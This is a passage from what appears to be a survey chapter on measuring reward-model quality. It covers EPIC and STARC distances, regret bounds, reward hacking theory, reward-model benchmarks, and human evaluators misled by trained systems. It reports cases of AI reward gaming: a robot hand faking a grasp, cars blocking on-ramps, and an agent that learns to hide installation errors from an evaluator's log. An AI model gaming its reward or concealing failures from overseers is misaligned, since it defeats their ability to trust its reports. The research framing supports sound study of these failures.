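Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step removes any potential term by putting each reward in a *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. The formula adjusts the reward for a move using the average reward for moves out of s′, for moves out of s, and for all moves. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, and subtracting the average over those moves cancels the change. Reward B averages 2 over moves out of the hall, −2 over moves out of the kitchen, and 0 over all moves. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.

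The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, called the *coverage distribution*. Then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. B's canonical column is twice A's, but correlation ignores scale, so the distance between A and B is 0. Without the canonical form, the same calculation would give 0.38.

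EPIC also gives a bound on regret. If π is the best policy for Û, then

regret of π ≤ 16 · K · ‖U‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖U‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. The number K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the trained system will do. At no step may any move be more than K times as likely under the best policy for U or for Û as it is in the coverage distribution. The bound also applies to environments the evaluator has never seen, provided this condition holds there.

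The bound on regret is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.9, K is 10 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01, the bound is 16, while the largest possible regret is 20.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance of several rewards from the true one, using moves from three sources, then trained agents on each reward. Training on the true reward gave a score of −5.2.

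| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good score whichever moves the researchers used to measure it. They designed the last reward to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near a "mirage", a spot on the far side of the wall that gives more reward than the goal. Random moves seldom reach the mirage and expert moves almost never do, so measuring with either makes the most harmful reward in the table appear to be the most accurate.

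### STARC

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out another harmless change that EPIC can treat as a difference between two rewards. In a given environment, only the average reward for an action affects which policy is better. If pressing a button sends the robot to the hall or the kitchen with equal probability, then giving 1 point for either room is equivalent to giving 2 points for the kitchen and none for the hall.

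STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that remove this difference too. One canonical form that does so is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now where the action actually leads, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, collects from s onwards. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance d between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

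To state the bounds, take the largest true loss that can result from replacing any policy with one that Û rates at least as highly. Divide it by the gap in true value between the best policy and the worst. Skalse and colleagues prove that this *worst-case regret* satisfies

c₁ · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ c₂ · d,

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

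EPIC has neither bound in this sense. Its bound is proportional to the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when all policies have nearly the same value. If the best policy is worth only 1 point more than the worst, a guarantee of losing at most 1 point is useless. EPIC also has no lower bound, because it can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can have a lower bound in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment, so a small STARC distance in Mara's home as it is now gives no guarantee after someone locks room A, while EPIC's weaker bound can still apply.

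However, EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as jumping between distant rooms. Learned rewards are often inaccurate for these moves because the training data contained nothing like them. Wulfe and colleagues made this criticism in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and proposed a variant, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous environment, where STARC has to be estimated from samples, it ranked four rewards correctly by their distance from the true one. But the estimated distance for a reward equivalent to the true one was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. This was not far below the 1.4 for a random reward, so only the order was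 informative.

### Low error and high regret

Developers usually know a preference model's average error on some dataset, not its EPIC or STARC distance. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret, even when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

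The case of a single choice between outcomes shows why both results hold. Let ε be the average absolute error of Û over the data, and let q be the share of the data made up by the rarest outcome. If the system picks x̂ over the best outcome, then Û must overrate x̂, underrate the best outcome, or both, and the two errors must add up to at least the regret. Each error enters the average with a weight of at least q. Therefore

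regret ≤ ε/q.

Regret can be kept below any chosen level by making the average error small enough. But if the rarest outcome is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 takes an average error below 0.00000001. An average error of 0.001 can still allow a regret of 1. For example, an outcome might be worth 1 less than the best outcome and be overrated by 1.5. If it makes up one in 2,000 of the data, it adds only 0.00075 to the average error, but the system still picks it.

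A penalty on KL divergence weakens this effect without removing it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a policy whose good outputs have a true value of 0 and whose bad outputs have a true value of −1. Suppose a proxy scores the good outputs 0 and the bad ones 1, and the policy initially produces one bad output in 1,000. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.004. Optimising the proxy with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each output's probability by e^(Û/λ), where Û is the output's proxy score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The chance of a bad output rises from 0.1% to 0.7% at λ = 0.5, 13% at λ = 0.2 and 96% at λ = 0.1. Rare outputs contribute little to the mean squared error, but the exponential factor can make them nearly all of what the optimised policy produces.

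Their general bound separates the two influences:

regret ≤ (1/(2λ)) × coverage factor × variance of the error.

Regret here includes the KL penalty. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability in the labelled data, across policies that optimise the proxy, the true reward or a blend of the two. In this example, the coverage factor is 957 at λ = 0.1, so a variance of 0.004 gives an upper bound of 19 on regret, compared with an actual regret of 1.6.

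Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting labels on outputs that optimisation might come to favour, even if the current policy rarely produces them. Suppose there are 100 equally rare bad outputs and each label corrects the proxy only for the output it describes. By their theorem, if 71,000 of the policy's ordinary outputs are labelled, there is a 95% probability that the system will still give a bad answer most of the time at λ = 0.1. About 1,500 labels chosen by their method are enough to correct the proxy on every bad output with the same probability. A proxy that generalises from one bad output to others would need fewer labels in both cases.

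*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average score for each prompt before measuring the error, because only the differences between replies' scores matter. This is similar to how EPIC removes potentials. The bound on regret derived from the remaining error again depends on coverage.

### When a proxy can never mislead

A stricter standard is that changing a policy to increase its proxy reward should never decrease its true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

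In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally looks safe. The omitted kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

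This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A plan of always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. A plan of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. The proof is short if a policy may randomize once at the start. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Choosing between these two with a suitable probability can match the value of any other policy on either reward. If matching some policy took a different probability for each reward, a mixture with a probability halfway between the two would score higher than that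 policy on one reward and lower on the other. The probabilities must therefore be equal, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

This result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, but not if we consider a finite list of policies, because every non-trivial list has some pairs of reward functions that are unhackable but not equivalent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this exception, proving that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one optimised for it and a reference policy.

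Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only evidence is a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, which optimisation is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a way to solve climate change. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for any realistic proxy, but it doesn't show that optimising the proxy will do harm.

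### Correlation under a starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before optimisation. They count it as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

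Their guarantee measures both gains over the base policy, in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.43 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.34, so improvement isn't guaranteed. χ² grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on outputs that are rare under the base policy. For the policy above that gives a bad output 96% of the time, the KL divergence is 6.4 and χ² is about 914.

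In the three-output example at the start, r is 0.88 and always choosing output C makes χ² equal to 49. The bound allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. In this example, their bound equals the actual loss. Neither bound covers policies that do things the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward for those things can be.

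Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy score. They measure the χ² divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because the effects of small changes in actions can accumulate. For example, slightly lower insulin doses can eventually lead to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives the true reward in four settings.

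| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not run |

Every time, optimising the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, but adding the penalty led to an improvement over the base policy. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, and finding it required the true reward. For the chatbot, a gold reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit its errors too.

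### What these measures offer when U is unknown

Without U, nobody can compute an EPIC or STARC distance from it. An evaluator can instead measure the distance to a stand-in P, such as a gold reward model. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so

distance(Û, U) ≤ distance(Û, P) + distance(P, U),

but the last term is unknown unless someone can query U often enough to estimate it. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be right. The groups would be less reassuring if the models shared errors, as the ensembles trained on the same comparisons did.

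The correlation r is easier to estimate, because it concerns only the base policy's behaviour. People can rate a sample of that policy's outputs, and the developer can compare their ratings with the proxy's scores. This works poorly if a rare output is extremely bad. Suppose true values usually vary by about 1 point, but one output in 10,000 is worth −1,000. That output accounts for nearly all the variance in U, so a proxy that misses it has almost no correlation with U. About 90% of samples of 1,000 outputs would not contain it, and in those samples the estimated correlation could be high.

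Even when the reference reward is known, distance from it may be a poor guide to performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots and revises them after seeing the results. The EPIC distance between these rewards and the reference reward supplied with each task was nearly unrelated to how well the robots did, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. These results are compatible with those from the maze, where the distances ranged from almost 0 to about 0.9. In the robot tasks, most average distances were between 0.2 and 0.45, and at such distances an upper bound on regret allows both good and bad performance.

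The reference rewards were exploitable too. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the two researchers who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward. An evaluator who used that reward as U would have recorded little regret for a robot that could not walk.

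## Testing preference models on comparisons they have not seen

Computing an EPIC or STARC distance requires a true reward function, and nobody has one for chatbots. Developers do have questions, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer is better. A reward-model benchmark is a collection of such questions that the reward model did not see in training. The recorded choices are the reference standard, and the model's score is the share of them it reproduces.

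### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its main part has 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing would get about 50% of pairs right.

| Category | Prompts | Typical pair |
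|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a weak model's answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer and a fluent answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or maths and a version with a mistake |

A fifth category contains older collections of human preferences and counts half as much as each of the others. One leading model, ArmoRM, scored 96.9%, 76.8%, 92.2% and 97.3% in the four categories above and 74.3% in the fifth. Its overall score was therefore (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

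The researchers chose or built most pairs in the four main categories so that one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other, rather than recording a vote between two ordinary answers.

By 2025 the best reward models scored near the maximum on this test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished and written by chatbot users. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct answer the highest score, so guessing gets 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

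Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a reward model to rank the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model with a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one would succeed on only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of questions if the three chances were independent.

The ties category contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but it scores red three points above green and green only one point above brown. Training a system on these scores would push it toward saying "red" more strongly than toward giving correct answers in general. The category's score therefore also depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread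 among the correct ones.

### When people disagree about the better answer

If people disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can match all of them. Suppose that in every pair, three quarters of people prefer the same answer. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, which is the highest possible accuracy. Two randomly chosen people agree only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore match people's choices more often than they match one another's, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

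According to Lambert and colleagues, such disagreement limits accuracy on the older preference collections to between 60% and 70%. Careful labelling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks and kept only those where a human checker confirmed an automatic score. When people judged 5% of the pairs again (about 67) without seeing earlier verdicts, they agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. With so few pairs, the agreement figure could easily be ten points off. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched 87% of the labels.

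A low score can also reflect a model's own errors, not just disagreement. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict preferences in a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic. When the models used text alone, the chance that a preferred answer outscored a rejected one was below 0.74 for every model. Adding four simple measurements (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, so at least part of the original shortfall came from the models' own errors.

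A benchmark can avoid most disagreement by using only questions with checkable answers, as RewardBench 2 largely does. But this leaves out matters of taste, where a person's preferences are hardest to infer from general standards.

### Whether a high score predicts a better system

A developer uses a benchmark to choose a reward model, so the score should predict how good a system trained on that reward model will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models trained on the same data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn played the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers measured each proxy's agreement with the gold model on RewardBench, optimised a language model against the proxy, and calculated

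(gold score after optimising the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising the gold model − starting gold score).

If the gold score starts at 1, reaches 3 when the system optimises the gold model, and reaches 2.5 when it optimises the proxy, then optimising the proxy captures 0.75 of the available gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies usually gave better systems, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. If the proxies' errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine s, the share of the apparent gain that is real. Accuracy would equal ½ + arcsin(√s)/π, so 75% accuracy would always mean that half the gain was real. The measured results included clear exceptions. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score hardly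 fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as the first model's proxies.

These ten models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and underlying language models. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 varied reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, mostly in maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for best-of-n. But most of these tasks have checkable answers, so the result is stronger evidence about finding correct answers than about satisfying preferences.

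The relationship between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested it on nine sets of tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good ones. Some reward models with top scores often failed to improve the language model because they were built on a different one. Results were also worse when the reward model and the language model were trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

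### Putting the trained systems before human voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge language models trained with different reward models. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. A small version of Llama 3.1 wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and a lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. They then trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation.

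The copies went to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers without knowing which systems wrote them. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and some untrained models. The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama 1178, which means the copy would be expected to win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A developer who had chosen the reward model behind one of those four copies for its good benchmark results would have seen no measurable improvement in these votes.

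Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to get lower scores from voters. RewardBench could still be useful for telling good reward models from bad ones. All nine had high scores, and when scores cover a narrow range, other differences between the models can matter more. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this, since scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for the ones they had trained themselves.

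Frick and colleagues also tested measures of their own. The best single predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. Using a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average improved the prediction further, with the correlation with later votes peaking at 0.80, possibly because a system in training can exploit any subject where its reward model is weak. However, the researchers compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. The earlier and later votes also came from the same website, whose users may have tastes that other people do not share.

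### A weak correlation among six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular person, whereas general benchmarks test whether they can identify one that most people would consider good. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

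The reward models' highest accuracy in any subject was 75.94%. They received neither the user's history nor the list of wishes, so they could succeed only where a user's wishes matched common standards of a good answer. A strong language model that received the list scored at least 97.8%. The reward models' errors therefore came mostly from missing information about the user.

Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to optimise a small language model. They used a larger language model to judge whether the resulting answers met the users' wishes.

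| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank on benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For reinforcement learning it is 0.37. Two earlier sets of personalised comparisons gave lower correlations, 0.09 for both sets with best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 with reinforcement learning.

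With only six models, chance alone often produces correlations this high. Of the 720 possible orders, about a third give at least 0.26 and a quarter give at least 0.37. The correlation would have to reach 0.83 for a random order to have less than a 5% chance of matching it. Removing just one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark and second in use, raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90.

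These results therefore cannot show whether the benchmark predicts performance, or whether it does so better than the earlier sets, because a real correlation of 0.7 could easily appear as 0.26 in a sample of six reward models. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on hundreds of questions. But those intervals measure how much accuracy would vary with different questions, and the uncertainty in the correlation comes mainly from having so few models.

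In one clear counterexample in the table, a reward model that was right little more than half the time produced a better system than four that were right about two thirds of the time. The benchmark still ranked the best reward model first, which is what a developer most needs, although a random order would do that one time in six.

### Different preferences and different subjects

A reward model might do better if the user explained what she wanted. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in a set respond to the same request in different styles, such as formal and brief or casual and detailed. Each answer has its own prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Because the best answer changes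 with the prompt, a reward model cannot succeed by always favouring the same style.

The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly but picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time. Even stating the preference in the prompt often didn't change the reward model's choice enough. But language models wrote the answers and prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the sets, so some of the errors may be disputable.

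Accuracy also varies by subject. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human votes on answers from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The first belongs to the company behind Chatbot Arena, which trained it on more than five million human preferences. The second, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is public.

| Subject | Pairs | Company's reward model | Public reward model |
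|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%, and had the best score on pairs in RMGAP, at 70%. Yet on coding it predicted votes only slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about seven points. Disagreement among voters cannot fully explain this poor result, because the company's model did much better on the same pairs. The company's model probably benefited from training on similar votes.

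The choice of reward model matters to anyone who uses one as a judge. Li and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots on everyday questions with each of two reward models, and the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. In law, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in the *RewardBench 2* paper, came 28th of the 38 models that Huang and colleagues tested.

### What a count of correct pairs leaves out

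Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two reward models each rank nine out of ten pairs correctly. On the tenth pair, the first model prefers an answer worth 6.9 to an answer worth 7, and the second prefers an answer worth 1 to an answer worth 9. Both score 90%, but the user loses 0.1 by following the first model on that pair and 8 by following the second.

Accuracy also depends on which answers the benchmark includes. Like a low average error, high accuracy does not guarantee low regret if the reward model is wrong about rare answers. Frick and colleagues observed overoptimisation with coding problems. They had each reward model choose one program from a set of 1 to 32 and checked whether it worked. For many reward models, the success rate eventually fell as the set grew.

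### Attempts to build a more predictive test

Using more answers per prompt makes a test more like best-of-n. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from two to five, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain captured rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for reinforcement learning. These improvements are smaller than the uncertainty in the two-answer figures. For a fixed total number of answers, extra answers per prompt generally helped more than extra prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. When the researchers simulated noisy human judges and fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra answers still helped for best-of-n, but the benefit soon diminished, and they did not significantly help for reinforcement learning.

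Accuracy also predicted best-of-n results better when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which optimises the system more strongly, comparing the best answers with middling ones worked better. A test should therefore concentrate on answers of the quality that the optimised system will produce.

Accuracy on comparisons from the same subject as the task sometimes predicts results better. In the same experiments, accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on maths pairs was the worst predictor of results in maths, with a correlation of 0.15, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

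Other benchmarks make the wrong answers harder to reject or include a best-of-n test. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content and not to style. Reward models that did better on it also brought larger best-of-n gains in maths and coding. RMB includes both pairs and best-of-n selections, and *RM-R1* (2025) describes it as covering more than 49 realistic scenarios.

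The most direct remedy is to test the reward model under optimisation, as Frick and colleagues did by using it to choose among up to 32 answers. This can reveal a decline that accuracy on pairs would miss, but only if the decline starts within the range tested. Choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 10 for the 60,000 draws in Gao's experiment. In the comparison with human votes, the success rate at 32 answers also predicted the results less well than accuracy on earlier votes did. Frick and colleagues suggest that such measures may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to overoptimisation than direct preference optimisation is.

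Training a system on each candidate reward model and asking people to judge the results avoids having to predict those judgments. However, this is so expensive that Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine reward models.

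## Human evaluators who approve of wrong answers

People who judge a finished system can also make mistakes. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two videos showed the better attempt. Instead of taking hold of an object, the hand learned to place itself in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

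### Scoring against a known reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which people compared clips one or two seconds long and kept making new comparisons as the system trained.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a programmed reward. They hid this reward from the system during training and used it to score the system's behaviour. In another version, they replaced the human evaluators with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of how much human error lowers the system's score.

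With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was from half as useful to just as useful as one from the program. In Atari games, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, the system trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human evaluators came from a single run, so some of the differences between tasks may be due to chance.

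The known reward also let the researchers detect a failure. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so the rallies went on almost indefinitely. For new behaviours, such as a backflip learned from about 900 comparisons, no true reward existed, so the researchers could judge the result only by watching it. Judging by watching had misled the evaluators of the robot hand.

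### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when evaluators have incomplete information. The evaluator sees some evidence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what might have happened. The *apparent value* of the system's behaviour is the average true value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely she considers each one. She knows what she wants and compares apparent values according to the Boltzmann rule, so her only errors besides those caused by incomplete information are random. If the same events always produce the same evidence, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

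The evaluator *overestimates* when the apparent value is above the true value and *underestimates* when it is below. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy leads to more overestimation on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy leads to less underestimation on average, but its true value is lower.

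The paper proves that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator, then the selected policy causes more overestimation than the truly best policy, less underestimation, or both. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's overestimation minus their underestimation. The selected policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy.

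In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and now tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can either let errors appear in the log or hide them, and the evaluator sees only the log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 11 to the evaluator, a logged failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because she dislikes having errors hidden from her.

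A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, which is worth 1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the apparent value of a hidden failure is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| | Errors logged | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 11 | 11 |
| True value of failure | −4 | −5 |
| Apparent value of failure | −4 | −2 |
| Average true value | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average apparent value | 3.5 | 4.5 |

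RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The evaluator could prevent this by assuming that more than five in six logs with no message about CUDA come from hidden failures, because hiding errors would then no longer look better to her.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the other failure, overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping has an apparent value of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors logged has a true and apparent value of −2.5, and hiding the errors looks slightly worse than logging them. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing, and the regret is 3.5.

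A learning method could take the evaluator's beliefs into account. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used her exact beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because her comparisons had not fully determined her preferences. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so nobody can tell from her answers whether she values the two cases differently. When the comparisons do determine her preferences, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but nobody has a precise description of a real evaluator's beliefs.

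### Comparing approval with correct answers

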